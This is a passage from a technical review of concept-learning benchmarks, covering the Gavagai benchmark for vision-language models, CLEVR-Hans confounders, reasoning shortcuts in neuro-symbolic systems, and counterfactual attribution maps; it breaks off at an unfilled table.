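Xu and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each stated rule matches the one that generated the problem, so it will probably reject a different rule even if that rule fits all twelve images. The judge agreed with people on 94% of 400 sampled answers, but when only 5% of answers are correct, a judge that rejected everything would agree with people 95% of the time. Even if all 24 disagreements were cases where the judge rejected a correct answer on new combinations, they would make up only 12% of the 200 answers sampled from that group.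 An error of that size could more than triple GPT-6-Sol's 5%, but it couldn't raise it to 84%.

CURI suggests a fairer method, at least for rules in a formal language. Its examples come with a list of every known rule that fits them. A grader could accept any rule on that list, or a dataset maker could add images until only one rule remains.

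## The Gavagai Benchmark: one positive and a few chosen negatives

If the possible rules are simple enough, a handful of images can eliminate all but one rule. In the Gavagai Benchmark of November 2026, Ogata and colleagues show a model one positive image and one to five negatives, then ask it to label new images. They choose each negative to eliminate particular hypotheses.

The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and a translator must work out what the word refers to. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" fit the speaker's behaviour equally well, because part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is. No negative example can separate these translations, just as no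 near miss can separate equivalent statements about a Kandinsky Figure. The benchmark's version can be solved because an image can show any of the benchmark's attributes without the others.

### Seven hypotheses from one image

Suppose the positive is a camel covered in bird feathers, with no markings. It has a shape (camel), a texture (feathers) and a pattern (plain). Each non-empty selection of these attributes is a hypothesis, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7. If V(I) is the set of attributes in an image I, a negative I⁻ eliminates a hypothesis h when

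h ⊆ V(I⁻).

The table shows what three possible negatives do to the seven hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Plain horse with feathers | Striped horse with feathers | Plain pig with scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel (the rule) | survives | survives | survives |
| Feathers | eliminated | eliminated | survives |
| Plain | eliminated | survives | eliminated |
| Feathers and plain | eliminated | survives | survives |
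| Camel and feathers | survives | survives | survives |
| Camel and plain | survives | survives | survives |
| Camel, feathers and plain | survives | survives | survives |

The plain horse with feathers differs from the positive only in the target attribute, like the near misses in Winston's arch lesson. Ogata and colleagues call it a full-elimination negative because it rules out both rival attributes at once. The striped horse and the scaly pig are partial-elimination negatives, which each rule out one rival attribute, so a model must combine the two negatives to rule out both.

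The last three hypotheses are stricter than the rule, so no negative can rule them out, and the model never gets a second positive that could. Ogata and colleagues solve this by assuming that the rule uses exactly one attribute. Then either the full-elimination negative or the two partial ones leave only "camel". This part of the benchmark therefore can't test a rule with two conditions, such as "a red triangle".

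### Making the images and the test questions

The synthetic images combine eight animal shapes, five textures and five patterns. Ogata and colleagues had a Gemini image generator draw 64 ordinary animals in various poses and settings, and 100 close-ups of animal surfaces. They then had it replace each animal's coat with one of these surfaces. Their editing instructions never named the texture, because a generator asked for elephant skin might also add an elephant's ears. Each shape appears against several backgrounds and each texture in four colours, so neither background nor colour reveals the label.

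Four people checked the 1,600 images for the right shape, the right surface and a natural look. After regenerating some of the failures, Ogata and colleagues kept the 1,103 images that all four accepted. Losing nearly a third of the images shows how much harder it is to change exactly one property of a realistic picture than of a drawn triangle.

Each of the 1,809 episodes has eight test images. Two share only the positive's shape, two only its texture, two only its pattern, and two share none of these. If the rule is a shape, such as "camel", the two camels are positive and the other six images are negative. Ogata and colleagues reuse the positive and test images with different negatives that make the texture or the pattern the rule, so a model that ignores the negatives cannot determine which rule applies.

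This regular design makes it easy to calculate what various strategies would score if a model saw every attribute correctly.

| Strategy | Positives right | Negatives right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the rival attributes, then apply the one left | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Accept anything that shares no attribute with a negative | 100% | 67% | 0.833 |
| Accept anything that shares an attribute with the positive | 100% | 33% | 0.667 |
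| Pick one of the positive's attributes at random | 33% | 78% | 0.556 |
| Require two or more of the positive's attributes | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |

A model could therefore reach 0.833 without looking at the positive. Ogata and colleagues gave 16 open-weight models only the positive or only the negatives. None scored above 0.58 either way, so these models evidently don't use the two best shortcuts. The published check doesn't cover the commercial models, whose scores are high enough for the 0.833 shortcut to matter.

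### Scores with and without a hint

When the instructions said that the rule depended on exactly one of shape, texture and pattern, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a balanced accuracy of 0.904 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had 0.886. Both narrowly beat the shortcut. Image encoders such as CLIP, which compare images without following instructions, scored about 0.61. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the model costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so a larger model might do better.

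Without the hint, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 0.748 and GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.714. Ogata and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to identify on their own which attributes could matter. But the hint also specifies that only one attribute counts. Without that restriction, "camel" and "camel and feathers" both fit the examples but give different labels for every positive test image, so a quarter of the labels are undetermined. A model that required both attributes would score 0.5 without making a logical mistake.

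Ogata and colleagues tested the two parts of the hint separately on six open-weight models that had already been told that a single hidden rule explained the labels. The score of Gemma 4 31B (31B means 31 billion parameters) rose from 0.631 to 0.656 when it was told the three categories, but fell to 0.593 when it was told only that a single property counted. Qwen3-VL 32B improved with either part, from 0.590 to 0.628 with the categories and to 0.619 with the single-property hint. The smaller models hardly benefited from either. The comparison leaves out the two commercial models, so the reason for their much larger drop is still unclear.

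A more structured reasoning procedure, called Hypothesize–Eliminate–Apply, also helped the larger open-weight models. The model describes the examples, proposes up to five rules and answers a yes/no question about every rule for every example, all in separate calls. It then applies the rule that fits the most examples. With no hint about the attributes, this raised InternVL3.5 38B's score from 0.584 to 0.660, while an instruction to think step by step in a single answer lowered it to 0.552. The procedure also produces a written rule that a person can check, whereas the ordinary task asks only for "positive" or "negative".

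The benchmark has no human scores. The nearest comparison is *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which showed 30 people pictures of objects with invented names, each beside an altered version, and asked whether both could have the name. The five models it tested, all older than Gemini 4 Argon, extended the names to altered objects that people rejected. People and models both rejected changes of shape more than changes of texture. The task included no negatives, so nothing in it made shape the right criterion. The encoders and larger open-weight models in the Gavagai Benchmark also did best when the rule was a shape, which suggests that when the rule is something else, negatives have to overcome an existing preference for shape.

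### Combining partial evidence

Full-elimination and partial-elimination negatives both determine the answer, so a perfect reasoner would score 1 with either. The table shows the models' actual scores. All except CLIP's were obtained with the hint.

| Model | Full elimination | Partial elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.896 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.711 | 0.621 |
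| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.683 | 0.628 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.629 | 0.601 |
| CLIP | 0.633 | 0.577 |

For the largest open-weight models, a single full-elimination negative gives most of the improvement, and further ones add little. Partial-elimination negatives help more gradually. Ogata and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble combining evidence from several images, while the commercial models do this much better.

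CLIP's scores make explanations of this kind less certain, because CLIP is an encoder that lists no hypotheses and its score still drops by 0.056 with partial-elimination negatives. Some of the difference may come from how closely the negatives resemble the positive. A full-elimination negative shares two of the positive's three attributes, so only the third differs. Ruling out resemblance as a cause requires a test without images.

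### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Ogata and colleagues gave models the attributes as text. In one condition, the model first looks at each image separately and chooses its shape, texture and pattern from a list, then solves the episode from those choices. In another, it receives the true attributes of every image. In a third, it receives the true rule and the true attributes of the test image, so it only has to apply the rule.

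| What the model receives | InternVL3.5 38B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The images | 0.617 | 0.659 |
| Its own readings, as text | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| The true attributes, as text | 0.959 | 0.777 |
| The true rule and the test image's true attributes | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The differences between the rows add up to the model's whole shortfall from a perfect score. For InternVL3.5 38B this is

1 − 0.617 = 0.064 + 0.278 + 0.041,

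where 0.064 is the cost of working from images instead of its own readings, 0.278 the cost of wrong readings and 0.041 the cost of failing to infer the rule from correct ones. For Qwen3-VL 32B the same three costs are 0.055, 0.063 and 0.223. InternVL3.5 38B reasons well from a correct description but chooses the wrong texture for 37% of images. Qwen3-VL 32B gets only 9% of textures wrong, yet often draws the wrong conclusion from a perfect description.

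The text version also gives better evidence about partial elimination. Given the true attributes, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.872 on full-elimination episodes and 0.658 on partial ones. Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.954 to 0.717, and InternVL3.5 38B fell only from 0.993 to 0.915. A simple program solves every episode of both kinds. The test used no images, so visual resemblance can't explain these drops.

However, the losses from perception and reasoning errors are not measured in the same way. A model that cannot reason gains little from correct attributes, even if its perception is poor, so its perception will look better than it is. Ogata and colleagues therefore also passed each model's own readings to a program that reasons perfectly. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B from 0.714 to 0.828, more than the true attributes did, and InternVL3.5 38B from 0.681 to only 0.718. The diagnoses for these two models stayed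 the same, but the one for Gemma 4 31B changed, because correct attributes helped it more (0.849) than perfect reasoning did (0.793).

One result suggests that InternVL3.5 38B's errors don't come simply from misreading images. On 679 test questions, about 5% of the total, it read every image correctly when shown them one at a time. If misreading were the main problem, its score on these questions should be close to 0.96. It scored 0.617 when working from the images, the same as its average on all questions. Ogata and colleagues warn that a model's answer about a single image may not match what it relies on when it classifies directly. Perhaps InternVL3.5 38B can read one image well enough but loses the details when it has to compare up to seven.

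The models mislabeled some images even when they were given the correct rule in words. When they had to classify the test image directly, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.876 and InternVL3.5 38B scored 0.806. If a model like these is used to check a stated rule against pictures, some of the apparent counterexamples will probably be misreadings of the image.

### Whether text isolates perception

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on Bongard-LOGO with GPT-4o. The model's accuracy rose from 62% to 73% when it first described each image separately, then solved the problem with these descriptions added. They read the model's reasoning on 100 problems and traced 32 of 38 errors to misperception without the descriptions, and 13 of 27 with them. They credit the improvement entirely to better perception.

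This is very close to Ogata and colleagues' comparison between images and a model's own readings. They attribute that difference to reasoning over images, and attribute only the further gain from true attributes to misreading. So the two groups give different names to much the same effect. I wouldn't rely on either label alone, because writing a description can help a model look more carefully and give it something easier to reason about.

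*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) makes the same point about supplying verified descriptions, which may help because the information is correct or because it is in text. Text can also lower scores, as when Gemma 4 12B scored 0.610 on the Gavagai images but 0.553 with their true attributes in words.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked models to describe 209 visual puzzles before answering them, and had another model judge the descriptions. Among the puzzles with correct descriptions, Claude Opus 5 answered about 91% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol about 88%. The paper's figures imply that the two models did about as well when the judge rejected their descriptions, with 27 of 30 and 28 of 32 answers right, so their errors after correct descriptions may not measure faulty reasoning. By contrast, the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 69% of the time with correct descriptions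 and about 23% with rejected ones. A strong model's description is thus a poor guide to why its answer is right or wrong.

### Newly described species

The species photographs mentioned earlier make up the other part of the benchmark. They show 297 species, nearly all of them animals, that biologists have formally described since 2025, so the species' names are unlikely to appear in models' training data. Each episode has one positive and three negatives from a chosen level of relatedness. The table gives balanced accuracy without any hint. BioCLIP 2 is an image encoder trained on pictures of organisms.

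| Closest group shared with the negatives | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Terra | Qwen3-VL 32B | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genus | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| Family | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
| Order | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.763 |
| Class | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Phylum | 0.926 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.826 |

Qwen3-VL 32B nearly matches the commercial models here, although it scored only 0.551 without a hint on the synthetic images. The gap is probably small because a positive test image shows the same species as the example and resembles it in almost every way, so a model can do well by judging overall similarity. In the synthetic part, a positive test image shares only one attribute with the example.

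The negative test images come from the same level of relatedness as the negative examples. Moving from phylum to genus therefore makes both the examples more informative and the test harder, so the falling scores don't show whether close relatives are better or worse for teaching. One could find out by fixing the test images and varying only the examples, as the synthetic part does. More negatives generally helped, especially at the genus, family and order levels.

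Ogata and colleagues also checked whether models could be telling positives from negatives by the source of the photographs. The positives come from scientific articles, and many of the negatives come from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. The researchers blacked out the backgrounds and added some negatives from articles. Models wrongly accepted negatives from the two sources about equally often, so they don't seem to have been relying on the source.

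In this part, the examples aren't guaranteed to settle the answer. Ogata and colleagues call a set of examples sufficient if all the surviving hypotheses label the test images the same way. They can prove sufficiency for the synthetic episodes but not here, because nobody can list every attribute of a real jumping spider. An error at the genus level might therefore come from insufficient examples, not only from misperception or a wrong rule.

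The feature that sets a new species apart may also lack a name, so a model could classify correctly without being able to explain its choice in words. For these photographs, Hypothesize–Eliminate–Apply uses cropped parts of the positive image instead of written rules. In one episode, it picked out a barbel, a whisker-like feeler near the mouth that none of the negatives had, and labelled every test image correctly. The procedure raised the average score of Qwen3-VL 32B from 0.854 to 0.865 but lowered that of InternVL3.5 38B from 0.847 to 0.829.

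## CLEVR-Hans and reasoning shortcuts: what near misses can and cannot repair

The Gavagai Benchmark includes examples chosen to show which rule is correct. CLEVR-Hans, the dataset from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), by contrast, leaves the images that would separate the rule from a shortcut out of the training set and puts them in the test set. Its name combines CLEVR, an existing collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

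### A grey cube in every training scene

CLEVR-Hans3, the smaller of two versions, has three classes with 3,000 training images each. A scene belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every class 1 training and validation image, but its colour is random in the test images. The grey colour is a confounder, a property that accompanies the class without being part of the rule. Class 2 requires a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test. Class 3 requires a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, and has no confounder.

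A network could wrongly learn that class 1 means "a large grey cube" or "a large grey cube and a large cylinder". Scenes from the other classes can contain a large grey cube without a large cylinder, and these near-miss negatives refute the first hypothesis. The second is stricter than the true rule, so only a positive that doesn't fit it can refute it, such as a large red cube with a large cylinder. The training set has no such positive, and the other classes can't supply one because no scene contains the full combination that defines another class. Adding near-miss negatives would therefore not repair this dataset, which lacks varied positives like the arch with a red top in Winston's lesson.

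Near-miss negatives do seem to help against the shortcut "a large grey cube". The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, keeps the same three classes and adds four. All the models recognised the shared classes better after training on it. Stammer and colleagues suggest this is because more scenes show a large grey cube under another label, which makes grey a weaker clue.

### Accuracy with and without the confounder

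The validation images have the same confounders as the training images, but the test images don't. The table shows the balanced accuracy of a convolutional network and a neuro-symbolic model, before and after a correction described below.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3: validation | CLEVR-Hans3: test | CLEVR-Hans7: validation | CLEVR-Hans7: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.55% | 70.34% | 96.09% | 84.50% |
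| Convolutional network, corrected | 99.69% | 70.77% | 96.08% | 89.26% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.55% | 81.71% | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected | 100.00% | 91.31% | 98.76% | 94.96% |

The convolutional network's test score is close to what complete reliance on grey would produce, although someone who saw only its validation score would think it had learned all three rules. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one in eight test images of class 1 still has a grey cube. A network that classified only those class 1 images correctly, and made no mistakes on the other two classes, would score (12.5 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 70.8%. Other mixtures of errors could give the same average, but Stammer and colleagues also found that the grey cube was the network's main difficulty and the metal sphere caused little trouble.

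The size of the drop depends on the model. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports a test accuracy of 48.71% for another standard network, ResNet18, and 75.13% for a system that classifies a scene by arguing from earlier cases.

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) reports that NEUMANN, the rule learner from the Kandinsky experiments, avoids the confounder, and credits NEUMANN's pretrained object recognition and carefully designed background knowledge. A preference for short rules may also help. "A large cube and a large cylinder" already fits the training images, so adding "grey" would make the rule longer without improving the fit. The same preference would lead to the wrong rule if the true rule did require grey.

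### Correcting a model through its explanations

The neuro-symbolic model has two parts. The first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, and Stammer and colleagues trained it beforehand on CLEVR scenes with labelled objects. The second, a network, classifies the scene from this list. An explanation scores every entry in the list, so it can show that the colour grey counted towards class 1, whereas a heat map of the convolutional network can show only that the cube mattered.

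To correct the model, Stammer and colleagues trained it with an extra penalty for wrong explanations:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ (A − e)².

Here e is the score the explanation gives an attribute, A is 1 if the attribute should matter and 0 if it shouldn't, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.71% to 91.31%. When the second part received perfect object descriptions, the corrected model was nearly always right, so much of the remaining error came from misread objects.

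Stammer and colleagues simulated the feedback in this experiment instead of collecting it from people. They computed A from the true class rules, so the feedback in effect identified the attributes in the rule for the model. The result shows how much a model can gain from perfect feedback, but not that a person would notice the confounder.

The same kind of correction hardly helped the convolutional network on CLEVR-Hans3. The simulated user marked the relevant objects in each image, and the heat maps moved towards them, but test accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The misleading grey is the colour of the cube itself, so a network can attend to the right object and still use the wrong property. Stammer and colleagues give a simpler example using handwritten digits, each with its own colour in training. A network scored 100% in training and 23% in the test, and when it mistook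 a zero for a nine, the heat map correctly highlighted the zero.

They also tried a correction that required much less work, a single instruction that grey should never matter. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the classes are equally large, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied by several points between runs, so these figures are rough, but the instruction seems to have mostly moved the errors to other classes.

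### Adding the missing images instead

The alternative is to change the training images. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to each garment, and a tint over the whole image.

Penalising explanations that highlighted areas outside the garment increased the garment's share of the heat map's total score by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on images where the shortcut was random rose by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points from training on extra images that showed only the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on these same test images, so all the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

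The extra images worked best against the corner square and the strongly linked backgrounds. They were less effective against the tint, because cutting out a garment doesn't remove its tint. The grey cube poses the same problem because it would still be grey in an image by itself, so the training set needs a cube of another colour.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which makes such images automatically:

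1. An image generator changes a training image just enough to flip the classifier's label.
2. A teacher who knows the task judges whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the changed image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the larger set.

For example, a classifier might use a watermark to detect smiles. The generator darkens the watermark on an unsmiling face, and the classifier changes its prediction to "smiling", but the teacher still labels the face "not smiling". The new image is both a counterfactual explanation of the classifier and a counterfactual figure for its shortcut.

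The table compares this method with RR-ClArC, which penalises a classifier for being sensitive to the confounder. Each score is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and confounder.

| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | Penalty (RR-ClArC) | Added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square; brightness of the background | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not; watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
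| Blond or not; gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on nine dataset versions, and adding images performed best on six. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the confounder, so this method also received nearly perfect feedback. RR-ClArC received the true confounder labels.

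Adding a few of the missing images may not be enough to remove the shortcut. In the task with squares, the confounder predicted the class in 98% of the 800 training images and failed in the other 16. The uncorrected network labelled all 16 correctly in training but only 1.8% of new images of that kind, because it had memorised the exceptions and still relied on the confounder.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

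These corrections need someone who can recognise the confounder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that explanation methods did poorly when the user didn't know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some heat maps also suggested a shortcut that the model wasn't using. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

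Later results are still mixed. Delzer and Bender grouped heat maps by similarity, hoping that images classified by the shortcut would form their own group. This gave usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions, sometimes after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could have produced them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) is more positive, reporting that explanations helped people detect biased models. But it adds that heat maps may fail when users need to know what a model is responding to as well as where in the image it is.

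*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested a method that measures how much a model relies on an image and how much on the accompanying text, then flags unusual cases. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, although the test groups were small. The method compares each case with a reference set in which shortcuts are rare. In CLEVR-Hans, every class 1 training image has the grey cube, so using these images as the reference set would make reliance on the cube look normal.

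Other methods look for patterns in the training data or across many explanations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traced predictions back to regions of particular training images, which revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution maps missed. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collected sounds that recurred in explanations and let people review them. This revealed that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. In most of these studies, the researchers planted or controlled the shortcut and so knew what to look for, which makes the studies weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody suspects.

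### Right labels from wrong concepts

In CLEVR-Hans, the neuro-symbolic model usually recognised the objects correctly but learned the wrong rule. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a different failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a system has the right rule and misidentifies what it sees but still produces the right final labels. In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will still stop correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous when another rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

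This can happen because researchers usually train such systems on the final labels alone, without labelling which objects are pedestrians. The Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner avoided the problem because its object detector learned from labelled shapes and colours.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* includes a Kandinsky variant in which reasoning shortcuts are unavoidable without further information. Each example has three images with three objects each. A network reports the colour and shape of every object, and a fixed logical formula then decides whether the three images share a pattern. They do if one of these statements is true of all three images:

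- All the objects have the same colour.
- Exactly two objects have the same colour.
- All the objects have different colours.
- One of the same three statements holds for shapes.

### Why no labelled image can reveal the swap

Suppose the network confuses colour with shape. It reports red objects as squares, blue ones as circles and yellow ones as triangles. It also reports squares as red, circles as blue and triangles as yellow. The following argument shows that its labels will always be right:

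1. The label depends only on the colours and shapes that the network reports.
2. The formula treats colours and shapes in exactly the same way, so exchanging them never changes the label.
3. The confused network therefore gives the same label as a correct network on every possible example.
4. A labelled example can expose a network only if the network gets its label wrong.
5. So no labelled example can expose the confused network, and that includes every near miss.

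In the case shown in the table, the first two images share only the pattern "all the same colour", so the label depends on the third image. The near miss changes one yellow square to red.

| Image | What it shows | What the confused network reports |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two red squares, a red circle | Two red squares, a blue square |
| Second | A blue square, a blue circle, a blue triangle | A red circle, a blue circle, a yellow circle |
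| Third, in a positive | Three yellow squares | Three red triangles |
| Third, in a near miss | Two yellow squares, a red square | Two red triangles, a red square |

With the three yellow squares, a correct network classifies the objects in each image as sharing a colour, while the confused network classifies them as sharing a shape, and both label the example positive. With the near miss, neither network detects a shared pattern, and both label it negative. The networks differ only in their explanations, and the confused network's explanation is false.

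In general, let g be the true concepts in an example, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the formula that turns concepts into a label. The labels cannot reveal the error if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

The condition covers only the concepts that occur in the data, so more examples can help if the equation fails for some combination missing from the data. BEARS gives an example in which a system learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 4 using only labelled sums. The training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four right, as does one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Adding 3 + 4 = 7 would rule out both. In the Kandinsky variant, the equation holds for every possible combination, so a larger dataset doesn't help.

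The network can also exchange red with blue or squares with circles without changing any label, because the formula doesn't refer to a particular colour or shape. There are six ways to assign the colour names and six ways to assign the shape names, and each combination can occur with or without the swap. At least 72 readings therefore give perfect labels, and only one of them is correct.

### Concept labels, other tasks and uncertainty

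Labelling the concepts themselves is the most direct remedy. An ideal learner choosing among the 72 readings would need only three labelled objects. A red square leaves eight readings, including the swap in the table, which is correct for red squares. A blue square, which works much like a near miss, then rules out every reading that swaps colour with shape and leaves two. A red circle can separate those two.

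Real networks need more labels because they must also learn what the shapes and colours look like. In the BEARS experiment, the system began with ten labelled red squares, enough to reach high label accuracy through a reasoning shortcut. It then queried labels for ten objects at a time. When BEARS chose the objects, more than 90% of the predicted concepts were correct after 50 queries. When the objects were chosen at random or by an ordinary network's uncertainty, concept accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

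BEARS finds useful objects by training several networks, five in this experiment. It rewards each network for predicting correct labels and for predicting different concepts from the others. Where the networks disagree, the labels probably don't determine the concepts, and BEARS assigns low confidence. Users can see that the concepts are uncertain, but they can't tell from this which interpretation is correct.

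In the task with sums, the systems got at least 90% of the labels right but only about 43% of the concepts, and they were very confident about both. For DeepProbLog, one of the systems tested, BEARS reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on concepts from 0.69 to 0.37. The gap for the sums rose slightly, from 0.02 to 0.09. On real dashcam images, the gap for concepts fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still large.

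A second task that uses the same concepts can also expose the swap. Suppose the network must also detect whether an image contains something red. An image with a single blue square is a negative, but the network with the swap reports a red circle and classifies the image as positive. This task would reduce the 72 readings to 12. Near misses become useful again because the new rule treats colour and shape differently.

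The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. For example, if the part that recognises shapes receives only the objects' outlines, it can't report colours as shapes, though it could still swap the shapes' names. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that how a system connects its logic to its neural network strongly affects how well it avoids reasoning shortcuts. But Marconato and colleagues stress that a new architecture alone won't remove the problem, and they consider it an open question how to do so reliably without many costly labels.

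A less demanding approach is to require that the system can redraw the image from the concepts it reports. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that this works only in limited settings. This requirement would not detect the Kandinsky swap, because the swapped concepts contain the same information as the correct ones. The paper instead proposes comparing new inputs with prototypes, which greatly reduces the number of possible shortcuts if the concepts form clear clusters.

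A dataset maker can check for such symmetries before training a model. For the Kandinsky formula, they only need to swap colour and shape and see that nothing changes. Larger rule systems are harder to check. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of reasoning shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means no known method does either quickly for every task.

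## Image pairs that test attribution maps

An attribution map, or heat map, can't be checked against a correct answer the way a classifier's labels can, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels a trained network uses. A pair of nearly identical images can provide a check. If a classifier labels them differently, the cause must be among the pixels that differ, so a good map should highlight some of those pixels and little else.

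### Maps that look sensible

People often judge maps by eye, which favours maps that highlight whatever the viewer would have looked at. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* describes a classifier that decides whether a face is young. For one correctly classified photograph, a popular method called Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the background. The classifier may have used the background, or the map may be wrong, and you can't tell which from the picture alone. A map that highlighted the person's skin would be just as uncertain, but fewer people would question it.

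In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) suggest that users may read a highlight as a prediction that changing the highlighted part might change the model's answer. They tested this reading on models that answer questions about written passages. With images, researchers can delete the highlighted pixels and measure how far the classifier's output falls, but it may fall only because an image with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers retrain the classifier on the damaged images, but then they are testing a different model.

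### Copying the highlighted part across

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, replaced image parts instead of deleting them. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an image generator called a cycle-GAN to translate images of one class into another and back. The generator trains separately from the classifier.
2. Translate a real image, and keep the pair only if the classifier gives the translated image a probability of at least 0.8 for the new class.
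3. Compute an attribution map from the two images together.
4. Copy the most strongly highlighted region from the real image into the translated one, which produces a hybrid.
5. Measure how far the classifier's output for the original class rises, then repeat with larger and larger regions.

For the third step, Eckstein and colleagues adapted existing attribution methods. One of these, Integrated Gradients, normally compares an image with a baseline such as a plain black image. They used the pair instead. If x_R is the real image, x_C the translated one and f_j the classifier's output for the new class, the score of pixel k is

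(x_C − x_R)_k × ∫₀¹ ∂f_j(x_R + α(x_C − x_R))/∂x_k dα.

The first factor is the difference in the pixel's value between the two images. The integral is the output's sensitivity to that pixel, averaged over a gradual blend from one image to the other. A pixel therefore scores highly only if it changed and the classifier responds to the change.

### The score

Let m be a mask that equals 1 in the copied region and 0 elsewhere. The hybrid is

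x_H = m·x_R + (1 − m)·x_C,

and the rise in the output for the original class i is f_i(x_H) − f_i(x_C). Eckstein and colleagues plot this rise against the share of the image copied, from none to all of it. The area under the curve is the DAC score, named after the paper's title, and they average it over all images and pairs of classes.

Suppose a triangle that covers 5% of an image determines its class. If a map highlights exactly the triangle, and copying the triangle moves the output from 0 to 1, the score is about 0.95. If the output rises steadily as more of the image is copied, the score is 0.5. A map that ranks the triangle below everything else scores at most 0.05.

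Even a perfect map can score below 1, because the translated image may keep a probability of up to 0.2 for its original class. At 0.2, the output can rise by only 0.8. The score is therefore better suited to comparing maps on the same pairs than to comparing results across datasets.

### Results on four datasets

The first dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits. The second, Synapses, contains electron microscope images of fly synapses, each of which releases one of six neurotransmitters. A network can recognise the neurotransmitter from these images, but human experts can't. Eckstein and colleagues made the other two datasets. In Disc-A, each image has one to six triangles, and the class depends on whether the number is even or odd. In Disc-B, each image shows two of three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and the class is the missing shape.

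The table shows some of the DAC scores. "Pixel difference" is a map made by subtracting one image from the other, without using the classifier.

| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
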